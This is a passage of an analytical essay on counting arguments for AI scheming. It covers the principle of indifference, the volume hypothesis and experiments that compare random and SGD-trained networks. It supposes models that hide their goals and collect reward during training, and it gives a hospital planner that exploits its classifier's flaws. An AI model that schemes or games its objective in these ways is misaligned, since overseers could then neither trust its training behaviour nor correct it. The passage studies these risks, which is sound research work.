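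But there is a good reason to divide saints and schemers unequally. If worn coins appear in training and earn reward, a saint that ignores them scores badly, so training settles whether saints value worn coins. It doesn't settle whether schemers value bent paperclips, because a schemer collects coins in training either way. Suppose training settles 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions for saints and none for schemers. That leaves 32 saint goals and 1,048,576 schemer goals, a ratio of 32,768 schemer goals to each saint goal. Adding ten questions that training leaves open for both, such as how much coins in other galaxies matter, would multiply both numbers by 1,024 and leave the ratio the same. The asymmetry is real, but its size depends on which questions we ask.

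Weighting goals by the length of their descriptions avoids part of this problem. Suppose "paperclips" takes 10 bits to specify and each extra bit halves the weight. The undivided goal then has a weight of 2^(−10). Answering the twenty questions takes 20 more bits, so each finer goal has a weight of 2^(−30). Together, the 2^20 finer goals have a weight of 2^(−10), the same as the undivided goal, so dividing a goal no longer makes it more probable.

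A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* used a similar idea to defend the counting argument. They argued that the list of goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". They treated counting goals in this way as equivalent to favouring simple programs, because a program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in memory is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness".

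Another commenter asked what counting adds if the conclusion depends on the probability weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Someone replied that one can always multiply the number of items by their relative probability, much as the odds rule does with multiplicities. But the relative probability is then a claim about which goals training favours, and a goal's description in English is weak evidence of how easily a network can represent it.

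### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

How finely to divide goals also depends on what a goal is. Belrose and Pope distinguish goal realism from goal reductionism. Under goal realism, a goal is something inside the system that causes its behaviour. The clearest case would be a network with a "slot" that holds the goal and an "engine" that pursues whatever the slot contains. Under goal reductionism, a network has many learned habits that different situations trigger, and people say it has a goal when that summarises its behaviour well.

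Realism gives us something definite to count. If the slot holds 20 bits, it has 1,048,576 possible contents, whatever we call them. Realism would also suit the philosopher Michael Huemer's version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, but suspect that many people who worry about scheming implicitly accept something like it. Even if there is a slot, its possible contents may not be equally probable, because training could produce some far more often than others.

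On the reductionist view, listing more goals only adds descriptions of behaviour. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation are the same goal, so the competent coin-lover and the incompetent coin-hater are one agent described in two ways. Counting goals then means counting functions, grouped by how we would summarise them. This does not show that schemers are rare, because saints and schemers still differ in behaviour.

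The two views also disagree about a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that if the black dots around a frog are usually flies, aiming at black dots feeds it just as well as aiming at flies. He thought there must be a fact about which one the frog is aiming at, and since natural selection could not favor one over the other, he concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following Alex Rosenberg, conclude instead that the frog has no goal that precise. A realist would count at least two possible goals here, while a reductionist would count them as different only if the frogs would behave differently around dots that are not flies.

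Belrose and Pope have two main arguments against slots. First, a network that could pursue any goal equally well would be inefficient, because it would have to store information that is useless for its current task and could not take shortcuts that work only for that task. Second, even an explicit inner objective may describe a system badly. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the winner might be a plan that exploits the classifier's flaws, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. The system's inner objective was meant to measure how well a plan avoids lawsuits, but the system would not be scheming cleverly to avoid them.

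The cost argument is good evidence against a perfectly separate goal slot, but a goal could be spread through a network and still be one cause of the network's behavior. The hospital example is less general because its planner searches in a single random step and its classifier knows only about past medical plans. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that a real inner search would probably look different, though they expect the same basic dynamics. A system that understood hospitals, courts and its own situation might pursue its objective more coherently.

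They also raise the possibility, in a footnote, that an agent's goals may depend partly on its surroundings. If the dots around a frog changed from flies to pellets while its brain stayed the same, some philosophers would say its goal had changed. If that is right, two networks with identical parameters could have different goals, so there would be no map from parameter settings to goals. A volume of parameter space would then not give the probability of a goal unless we also specified the environment.

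## Equal weights and the probabilities that training induces

To make a prediction from a count of networks, algorithms or goals, we need to know how probable each item is. One way to assign probabilities is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on the level at which we apply the principle, and the best-developed rule for choosing a level favours weights over goals. Another way is to use how often a given training procedure would produce each kind of network. These frequencies don't rest on any assumption of equal probability, and they determine the probabilities at every coarser level, but they are hard to compute and depend on more than the volume of parameter space each kind occupies.

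### Cubes and chords

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides up to 1 foot long, and we know nothing else about it. If all lengths are equally probable, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides shorter than 1/2 foot. But a cube has such sides exactly when its faces are smaller than 1/4 of a square foot. If all face areas up to 1 square foot are equally probable, the chance is 1/4. If all volumes up to 1 cubic foot are equally probable, it is 1/8. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, takes the lengths and areas from an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

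An older puzzle, which Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, concerns a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle inside the circle with its corners on the edge. How probable is it that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle? The blog post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) works through three answers:

- If we pick two random points on the edge, the answer is 1/3. Put the triangle's corner at the first point, and the second has to land on the opposite third of the edge.
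- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to lie in an inner circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

The post's writer concludes that "random" means nothing until we know how someone picks the chord, and that the same is true of a random goal. A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals we might choose. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and compared it to counting all the DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse. Only a minute fraction of that DNA might also produce legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces them. The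 writer still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but that they provide less the further they are from how training works.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether. They argue that the even odds of coins and dice don't support it, since people design dice to land evenly and would stop using coins that didn't. The principle also fails for a die if we count its orientations in space instead of its faces, because dice almost never come to rest on a corner.

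### Jaynes's straws

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought Bertrand's question had one right answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagined tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so he argued that the answer, if there is one, can't depend on them.

Let R be the circle's radius. If the answer has to be the same for circles of every size, the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre must be

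(r/R)^q

for some positive number q. Picking a point along a radius corresponds to q = 1, and picking a midpoint inside the circle corresponds to q = 2. Picking two points on the edge doesn't fit any q, because straws that followed this pattern on one circle would break it on a smaller circle inside. Jaynes then required the answer to stay the same if the circle moves slightly. Only q = 1 survives, which gives a probability of 1/2. He and a colleague tossed broom straws at a 5-inch circle from a standing position, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

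Whether the symmetries single out one answer is disputed. Alon Drory argues that the same symmetries can yield all three classic answers, and others too, in a paper discussed in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015).

Jaynes cautioned that having no reason to prefer one event to another doesn't make the two happen equally often. His prediction worked because a person who can barely hit a small circle can't control where on it the straws land. He granted that a precise machine could toss straws to produce any pattern of chords. His caution matters more for neural networks because training resembles the machine more than the person, since SGD steers towards low loss at every step.

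It is also unclear which symmetries to use for a network. Suppose our distribution for the size of one weight must be the same whatever unit we use. Then the range from 1 to 2 must have the same probability as the range from 2 to 4, and so on through infinitely many doublings, so the probabilities can't add up to 1. For goals, we would have to know which swaps make no difference. Exchanging "coins" and "paperclips" leaves the problem unchanged only if training treats them alike, and people disagree about whether it does.

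Jaynes tried to show that Bertrand's question has a single answer. According to *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2022), the only other strategy for resolving the paradox is to draw distinctions that split one ambiguous question into several clear ones, and the main attempt to do this fails. Applied to scheming, this strategy would give us separate questions about goals, algorithms, functions and parameter settings, but we would still need to know which question's answer predicts what training produces.

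### White's defence

The philosopher Roger White defended the principle in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), arguing that the paradoxes rest on a mistake about what our evidence supports. Dividing the cubes' face areas into four equal ranges shows how his argument works.

Suppose our evidence supports short sides and long sides equally, and also supports each of the four ranges of areas equally. Short sides correspond to the lowest range, and long sides to the other three together. So the evidence supports the lowest range as strongly as the second range, and also as strongly as the upper three together. It must then support the second range alone as strongly as the second, third and fourth together. We reached this absurd result without using any probabilities. White concludes that at least one of our judgements about the evidence was wrong, and that the contradiction therefore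 doesn't count against the principle of indifference.

Critics reply that having no reason to favour either of two possibilities may mean that we can't compare them, rather than that the evidence supports them equally, in which case the chain of equal support breaks. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a similar view of superintelligent AI and declines to assign 50% to an outcome merely because we know so little. A commenter answered that the bets we would accept still reveal a probability. The author partly agreed, but said that this refusal might show up as an unwillingness to bet at near-even odds.

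In the earlier four-level example, equal weights on goals gave non-schemers a probability of 10%, and equal weights on parameter settings gave them 75%. If White is right, our evidence can't be neutral both between goals and between parameter settings, but we still have to find out which judgement of neutrality was wrong.

### What Huemer's rule selects

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer (2009) proposes a version of the principle that does give a way to choose. It assigns equal probabilities at the most explanatorily basic level. One fact is more basic than another if it causes the other, comes before it in time, concerns the parts of a whole that the other concerns, or makes the other true.

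Suppose someone draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag and leaves a lamp on only if the marble is red. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, the probability of red is 1/2. If the three colours are equally likely, that probability is 1/3. Huemer favours 1/3 because the draw determines whether the lamp is on.

In another of his examples, which is closer to neural networks, scientists put an artificial brain in one of 4 million possible physical states. Of these, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasurable and the rest are neutral. Equal weights on the three kinds of feeling give a 1/3 chance that the brain is in pain, while equal weights on physical states give 2.5%. Huemer chooses 2.5% because the brain's physical state determines what it feels.

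The choice of level can still matter after we gather data. Suppose a process always has outcome A or B, and the first 98 outcomes are all A. If we started by giving every sequence of outcomes equal probability, the chance that the next outcome is A is still 50%. If we started by giving every possible underlying chance of A equal probability, it is 99%. Huemer prefers the second starting point because he takes the underlying chance to explain the outcomes.

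A trained network's weights and input determine every step of its computation, so its procedure, its behaviour and any goal inside it depend on its weights, much as feelings depend on the brain's physical state. Under Huemer's rule, we should therefore assign equal probabilities to weights rather than to procedures or goals. This counts against the strict counting argument, at least when it relies on equal probabilities for goals.

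Belrose and Pope apply the rule only to goals and behaviour, where the answer depends on the dispute between goal realism and goal reductionism. But even if a network has a separate goal slot, the weights store the slot's contents, so the weights are still more basic.

However, the rule applies to the causes of trained weights too, and training produces these weights from starting weights, data and random choices. If we follow the rule back to the starting weights, we no longer need the principle of indifference, because developers choose the distribution they draw these weights from.

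One could go back even further, to the computer's random number generator or the physics of its chips. Smithson worries that Huemer's rule could require us to always apply indifference at the level of fundamental physics. He avoids this by letting background knowledge make the lower levels irrelevant. For example, if we know that a deck has one card of each type, we can ignore the microscopic differences between cards. Similarly, if we know a network's initialisation distribution, we can ignore the details of the generator and the chips.

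The rule has other limits. Huemer accepts that sometimes neither of two descriptions is more basic, and that we may not know what the most basic level is. Smithson doubts that the rule settles the cube factory problem. He also shows that choosing a level isn't enough, because we can divide the same level in different ways. If we give equal probability to every specific law of nature that could govern a process, probabilistic laws get more total probability than deterministic ones just because there are more of them. Smithson thinks this is clearly the wrong way to settle what kind of laws there are. We face the same problem with a weight w, since spreading probability evenly over w is different from spreading it evenly over 1/w.

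### The distribution over trained networks

If we know how developers train a network, we can define the probability of each outcome without the principle of indifference. Let θ₀ be the starting parameter setting, which developers draw from the initialisation distribution. Let ω stand for all the random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Once the developers have fixed the data, the step size and the length of training, θ₀ and ω determine the trained setting, which we can write as T(θ₀, ω). For any set A of parameter settings,

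P(A) = the probability of drawing θ₀ and ω such that T(θ₀, ω) is in A

This is an induced distribution, but here the map goes from starting points and random choices to trained settings.

Now let g be a map from parameter settings to some coarser level, such as functions. A trained network belongs to a class C at that level exactly when its parameter setting is in the preimage of C. So

P(C) = the probability of drawing θ₀ and ω such that g(T(θ₀, ω)) is in C

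Once we know the training procedure and g, we have nothing left to choose. A class also keeps the same share no matter how many levels we carry this one distribution through, as in the four-level example.

This requires each parameter setting to belong to exactly one class. Otherwise we also need the conditional probabilities from "How a count changes under a many-to-one map".

This kind of probability describes repeated runs of the same training procedure. If developers ran it 1,000 times with new random draws and 30 of the trained models were schemers, they would estimate the probability of a schemer at 3%. Doing this for a large model would be far too expensive, and it would also require a reliable way to recognise schemers. So the argument establishes which distribution matters but not what that distribution is, and not knowing T doesn't make all its possible results equally probable.

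### Why the volume at the end is not enough

Suppose a network has a single weight, whose starting value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The loss is low in region A, from 3 to 4, and in region B, from 8 to 10. It is highest at 7, between the two regions. Training moves the weight downhill and stops as soon as the loss is low. The weight ends up in A if it starts below 7 and in B if it starts above 7.

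| What we measure | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of low-loss regions | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Width of the low-loss region | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Width of the starting points that lead there | 7 | 3 | 70% |

Only the last row gives the probability of each outcome. B has twice as much low-loss volume as A, but training ends in A more than twice as often as in B. These probabilities also depend on the training method. If larger steps carried every weight that started between 6 and 7 over the ridge, A's share would fall to 60%, although the loss at each point would be the same.

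Scherlis and Belrose give a general formula for the difference between volume and probability. With volume again measured by initialisation probability, they define a density, which compares the probability after training with the probability before it. Then

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (mean density in A / mean density in B)

In the example, A's probability rises from 10% to 70%, so its mean density is 7. B's rises from 20% to 30%, so its mean density is 1.5. The ratio of A's volume to B's is 1/2 and the ratio of their densities is 14/3, and multiplying the two gives odds of 7 to 3 for A. Before training, the density is 1 everywhere, so volume alone determines the odds. After training, the volumes give the correct odds only if the mean densities are equal.

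Trained networks occupy very small volumes of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Training can reach such a network with reasonable probability only if it raises the probability density there by a comparable factor. It is far from obvious that factors this large would be nearly equal for two different regions.

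### The volume hypothesis in its strong and basin forms

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that generalise mainly because they fill more of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose set out several versions. Under the strong version, training draws networks from a Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at a parameter setting θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ))

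where ρ is a prior related to the initialisation distribution and L is the training loss. Two settings with the same prior density and the same loss are then equally probable. If two regions have the same low loss throughout, their odds depend only on their volumes.

In this picture, the optimiser (the method that updates the weights) lowers the loss, and the architecture separately makes simple functions common in parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose find the picture helpful but think the strong version is probably false for real networks. The strong version is true in principle for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds suitable noise to the updates, but only after unrealistically long training.

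Ordinary SGD faces a further problem, which we can see with two weights, x and y. Suppose the loss is

L = (x² + 4y²)/2

so that it curves four times as strongly in the y direction. Both weights start with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. If training takes very small steps and has no noise, after time t the spread is e^(−t) in x and e^(−4t) in y. At t = 2, these are about 0.14 and 0.0003, a ratio of roughly 400. In a Bayesian posterior with this loss, the spread in x would be at most twice the spread in y, however much data there was. Longer training only makes the mismatch worse.

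Noise of equal strength in every direction would eventually fix this. But SGD's noise comes from its random batches and tends to be stronger in steeper directions, so it doesn't produce the Bayesian shape either. Scherlis and Belrose therefore reject the strong version within a single basin.

Their basin version applies only between basins. The total probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the initialisation probability of the neighbourhood that contains it, however unevenly the endpoints are spread within that region. The prediction depends on what counts as the neighbourhood. Scherlis and Belrose generally use "neighbourhood" for a region where the loss stays low, and "basin" for the whole area from which training flows towards such a region.

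In the one-weight example, comparing the sizes of the low-loss regions gives the wrong odds, 1 to 2. The correct odds, 7 to 3, come from comparing how many starting points lead to each region, but this method is correct by definition if training has no random choices. The basin version is therefore a substantive claim only if low-loss volume is a good guide to the volume of starting points. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that future work could measure the volume of starting points directly, which would give almost exactly the probability that SGD produces a given behaviour.

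They also propose a weaker version, which only requires the logarithm of the volume ratio to be larger in absolute value than the logarithm of the density ratio. If this held for saints and schemers with equally low training loss, the class with more volume would also be more probable, though not necessarily by the same factor. It fails in the one-weight example, where the density ratio of 14/3 is farther from 1 on a log scale than the volume ratio of 1/2.

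The choice of optimiser could matter too. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, often generalise worse than SGD. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this is because they behave somewhat like natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the function rather than the weights. If one function's region is 100 times as wide as another's, an optimiser that takes equal steps in weight space spends much longer crossing the wider one. An optimiser that takes equal steps in function space would cross both in about the same time, so the wider region would lose much of its advantage.

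If Scherlis and Belrose are right, adaptive optimisers partly undo the bias towards functions with large preimages. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat regions, would have the opposite effect. They have not tested this explanation, but it gives a reason to doubt that one set of volumes predicts the results of every optimiser.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to study Bayesian learning, gives a more precise version of the link between volume and probability. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most c above the minimum. As c approaches zero,

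V(c) scales as c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A region with a smaller λ shrinks more slowly as we demand a lower loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction and the network has N parameters, λ is N/2. It can be smaller if the loss is flatter in some directions.

For the two-unit network in "From parameters to functions", the volume shrank like c^7 for the function that needs both units and like c^5 for the simpler one, where c was a tolerance on outputs. Squared error grows with the square of the difference in outputs, so the exponents halve when the tolerance is on loss instead. λ is therefore about 3.5 for the function that needs both units and 2.5 for the simpler one.

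To turn λ into odds, suppose there are n training examples and L now stands for the average loss per example. A Bayesian learner gives a setting with an extra loss of c a weight proportional to e^(−nc). This is close to 1 if c is much smaller than 1/n, and close to 0 if c is much larger. The total weight of a region is therefore roughly its volume at c = 1/n, which is about n^(−λ). For two regions with the same minimum loss,

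odds of region 1 to region 2 ≈ n^(λ₂ − λ₁)

If λ is 10 for the first region and 12 for the second, and there are a million training examples, the odds are

(10^6)^(12 − 10) = 10^12 to 1

in favour of the first. With 1,000 examples they would be 10^6 to 1. These figures leave out constants, which can matter. If the volumes were exactly c^10 and c^12, adding up the weights precisely would divide the odds by 132, leaving about 8 × 10^9 to 1 for a million examples.

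The regions also need to have almost exactly the same loss. If the second region's loss were lower by δ per example, its weight would be multiplied by e^(nδ). With a million examples, a δ of 0.000028 is enough to cancel odds of 10^12 to 1. A schemer that performed worse than a saint by this amount would lose an advantage of two units in λ.

The formula describes a Bayesian learner. Applying it to SGD requires something close to the strong volume hypothesis, so the objections to that hypothesis also apply here. The section "Experiments that compare random weights with trained ones" covers how closely training matches the formula's predictions.

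### Starting from a pretrained network

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They start from random weights and pretrain the network to predict text. Later they fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, and these stages start from the pretrained weights. If T₁ is pretraining and T₂ is all the later training, the final setting is

T₂(T₁(θ₀, ω₁), ω₂)

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the random choices in each stage. The probability of each class still follows from adding up all the draws that lead to it.

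But after pretraining, developers have one particular network, and only the random choices in later training remain. In the one-weight example, later training on the same loss would always end in A if pretraining had left the weight at 6.5, and always in B if it had left the weight at 7.5. A's 70% share is the right probability for someone who knows only that the weight started at random, but knowing the pretrained weight changes it to 100% or 0%. A region might have a very large volume under the initialisation distribution and still be unreachable from the pretrained network.

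A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrated how much the stages of training could matter, using numbers they said had just popped into their head. They put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about 1 in 10^9999, rising to around 20% for one built from a pretrained network and perhaps 50% after further training. These figures aren't evidence, but on this view counting describes only the random networks, and nearly all the work of estimating the odds is finding out how training changes them.

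Reinforcement learning can also tie a model to its starting point directly. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's score as its output probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Belrose and Pope note that this amounts to Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The best possible result gives an answer y a probability proportional to

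π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers earn the same reward and the starting model gives one of them 100 times as often, the ratio stays at 100 to 1. The rarer answer overtakes the other only if its reward is higher by more than about 4.6β.

Developers can instead add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. Belrose and Pope point out that the prior is then uniform over all possible actions. Two answers with the same reward end up equally probable, even if the starting model almost never gave one of them. The training objective therefore includes equal weights, but they apply to actions rather than goals.

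Both results describe the best solution to the training objective, which real training may not reach. They also concern the answers a single model gives, not the probability that training produces that model. A saint and a schemer could give the same answers with the same probabilities throughout training, so a KL penalty on those answers would not distinguish them.

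## Experiments that compare random weights with trained ones

If training picked among the networks that fit the data in proportion to their volume in parameter space, it would produce the same kinds of network as drawing random weights repeatedly until a network gets every training example right. Any systematic difference between the two would have to come from the training procedure. Researchers have made this comparison in several ways and reached conflicting conclusions. All of them grouped networks by their outputs, so their results cover parameter settings and functions but not algorithms or goals.

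### A million training runs

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping each run once the network classified every image correctly. They then recorded its answers to 100 test images as a string of zeros and ones, and counted each distinct string as one function.

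The frequency of a string estimates the probability that training produces the function it represents. These frequencies directly measure the distribution over trained networks from "Equal weights and the probabilities that training induces", but only for one small task and a coarse definition of a function.

The researchers compared this with the probability that random weights compute f, once we discard every network that gets a training image wrong:

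P(f given a perfect fit) = P(f) / P(fit)

Here f is any function that fits the training images, P(f) is its probability under the initialisation distribution, and P(fit) is the total probability of all such functions. Almost no random network classifies 10,000 images correctly, so the researchers used an approximation instead of drawing weights until one did. As hidden layers get wider, the distribution of random networks' outputs on a set of images approaches a many-dimensional bell curve, known as a Gaussian process. A formula then gives the distribution of outputs on the test images, given any outputs on the training images. The researchers drew a million strings from this distribution without building a network.

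The two samples of a million had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for random weights. If all 2^100 possible strings (about 1.3 × 10^30) were equally probable, the samples would almost certainly have had none in common. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each case, and the probabilities of each under SGD and random weights usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The SGD-trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, compared with 1.61% for random weights.

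These results also show that the preimages differ greatly in size. Only 166,751 of the strings, about one in 8 × 10^24, contain three errors or fewer, yet both methods averaged fewer than two errors.

The researchers found similar correlations for other network types, for photos of clothing and film reviews, and for other optimisers, including Adam. An idealised version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, was a worse match. The functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The researchers suspect the small steps are responsible, which would mean that details of the optimiser affect the outcome.

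How much this shows about real networks depends on the approximation. Earlier work found it accurate for the functions that wide random networks compute before training, but critics object that it assumes infinite width. The approximation also changes what "fitting the data" means. The match was closest when the researchers treated the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and required outputs near those values. This is stricter than requiring the right label, because it excludes networks that barely get an image right. When the researchers required only the right label, they needed a further approximation, and the match was still strong but less exact.

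Agreement to within a factor of ten is impressive when probabilities vary by dozens of orders of magnitude. It is enough to explain why networks generalise, but too loose to show which of two outcomes with similar probabilities is more likely. If each probability can be off by a factor of ten, their ratio can be off by a factor of 100, so predicted odds of 3 to 1 could be anywhere between 300 to 1 and about 1 to 33.

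### Guess and Check

Chiang and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled the weights of actual networks and kept the networks with no training errors, a method they called Guess and Check. According to Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, these networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the architecture explains most of generalisation and that SGD's bias is secondary.

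The number of random networks that Guess and Check must try before one fits the training data grows exponentially with the number of examples. For comparison, someone who answers 32 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, though random networks don't follow this figure exactly. Peleg and Hein therefore used only two classes and at most 32 training images.

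In their main comparison, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 small image classifiers with SGD and 2,000 by guessing weights, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Following Chiang and colleagues, they first drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The SGD networks classified 83.6% of the test images correctly, and the guessed networks 82.8%. When they scaled the starting weights to suit each layer, as developers normally do, the SGD networks' accuracy rose to 96.3%. The guessed networks did about as well as before, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class these networks pick.

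SGD did badly in the first case because large weights produce large outputs. Once such a network gets every training image right, its loss is close to zero, so the gradients are tiny and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein argue that Chiang and colleagues compared random networks with half-trained ones. With proper starting weights, the random networks made more than four times as many errors as those trained with SGD.

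Peleg and Hein also took guessed networks, which already fit the training images perfectly, and trained them further with SGD. The networks' test accuracy improved in almost every case. So with this little data, the networks that generalise best fill only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training images, but SGD still reaches them. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for tiny training sets.

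Peleg and Hein then varied the networks' width and depth. SGD's accuracy improved as networks got wider, but the guessed networks' accuracy hardly changed, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth made the guessed networks worse, and SGD's networks got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

Chiang and colleagues had concluded instead that widening a network gives good solutions more volume. The disagreement is partly about how to compare losses. Scaling up the weights of a network with no training errors lowers its loss without changing any of its answers, so researchers have to correct for scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the sizes of the layers' weights, while Peleg and Hein divided them by how steeply the outputs can change as the image changes. Among networks with the same corrected loss, wider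 guessed networks look better under the first correction and worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on test accuracy alone, which needs no correction.

### Counting settings with a random walk

To study larger training sets, researchers need a way to measure how many weight settings fit the data without relying on random guesses to find them. Several groups have used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which comes from physics. It is easiest to explain for the networks in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, where every weight is either −1 or 1.

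The smallest of these networks has 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 possible settings, or about 10^22,866. The researchers wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. The algorithm estimates this with a random walk through the settings:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and work out the new network's A and Q.
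3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this is above 1. Otherwise, go back to the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and reset the visit counts.

The third step steers the walk away from pairs estimated to be common, and the fourth raises the estimate for any pair where the walk spends a lot of time. Suppose there are only two groups of settings, one 1,000 times as large as the other. At first the walk is nearly always in the large group. After seven steps there, the large group's estimate is about 1,100 times the small group's. The walk then accepts every move into the small group but only about one in 1,100 moves back, which roughly makes up for the difference in size. As f shrinks towards 1, the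 estimates settle near the true ratio. The algorithm gives only ratios, which are enough to compare classes.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this method to a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, those that filled most of the volume had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

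In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to four tasks and to networks with 116 to more than a million parameters. They used continuous weights and methods for simulating molecules. They define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of settings with a given training loss and test performance, so a difference of 10 in entropy is a factor of about 22,000 in volume. At low training loss, the settings with the highest entropy generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. According to the journal version (2026), this "high-entropy advantage" is stronger in narrower networks. It faded in a network 1,000 units wide.

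The finding supports the volume hypothesis's claim that good solutions fill more of parameter space than bad ones, but it counts against the claim that SGD draws settings in proportion to volume. If SGD did so, it would almost always land where the volume is greatest, and there would be no advantage to measure. In the narrower networks, SGD did worse than volume alone predicts.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) found a larger advantage in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only generalises much later. Its explanation is that gradient-based optimisers can lower the loss so quickly that they trap the network in a region that generalises badly, much as a liquid that cools too fast turns into glass instead of a crystal.

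*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-entropy networks with networks trained by AdamW, a variant of Adam, on modular arithmetic. Both kinds generalised well at first. The researchers then trained them to memorise new, noisy data. Afterwards, the high-entropy networks still got about 95% right on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. So random and trained networks with the same test accuracy could still respond differently to further training.

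### Does SGD's advantage shrink with more data?

Peleg and Hein found that SGD did much better than random networks, while Yang and colleagues mostly found that it did worse. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* attributes this conflict to the amount of data, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues used far more. To test this, the researchers trained three networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Besides the smallest network, they used a deeper one with 76,282 weights and a wider one with 151,862.

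The table shows test accuracy in percent. The first number in each pair is the most common accuracy among parameter settings with no training errors, which a random draw from those settings would almost certainly have. The second is the average accuracy of networks trained with small batches.

| Training images | Smallest network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5, 55.9 | 29.5, 46.2 | 30.9, 58.0 |
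| Digits, 300 | 66.6, 78.3 | 70.5, 77.0 | 68.7, 83.6 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0, 81.7 | 72.9, 80.0 | 77.1, 87.3 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7, 56.3 | 32.4, 49.9 | 33.4, 59.0 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1, 69.4 | 61.5, 67.6 | 62.0, 76.9 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3, 75.7 | 65.6, 72.4 | 68.1, 79.8 |

Training beat random sampling in every case, but its average lead fell from 23 percentage points with 30 images to 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. The researchers conclude that the advantage generally shrinks as the data grows. They also found that the settings with no training errors clustered more tightly around a single test accuracy.

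The trained networks' lead fell mostly between 30 and 300 images, and in three of the six cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600. The lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, which can make the trend look stronger than it is. Random networks made on average 1.52 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images, and still made 1.45 times as many with 600.

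The researchers also trained networks on all the images at once instead of in small batches. These networks usually did even better, so the randomness of the batches can't be the main source of the advantage. Random networks made 1.64 times as many errors as these networks with 30 images and 1.71 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of training didn't shrink as the number of images grew.

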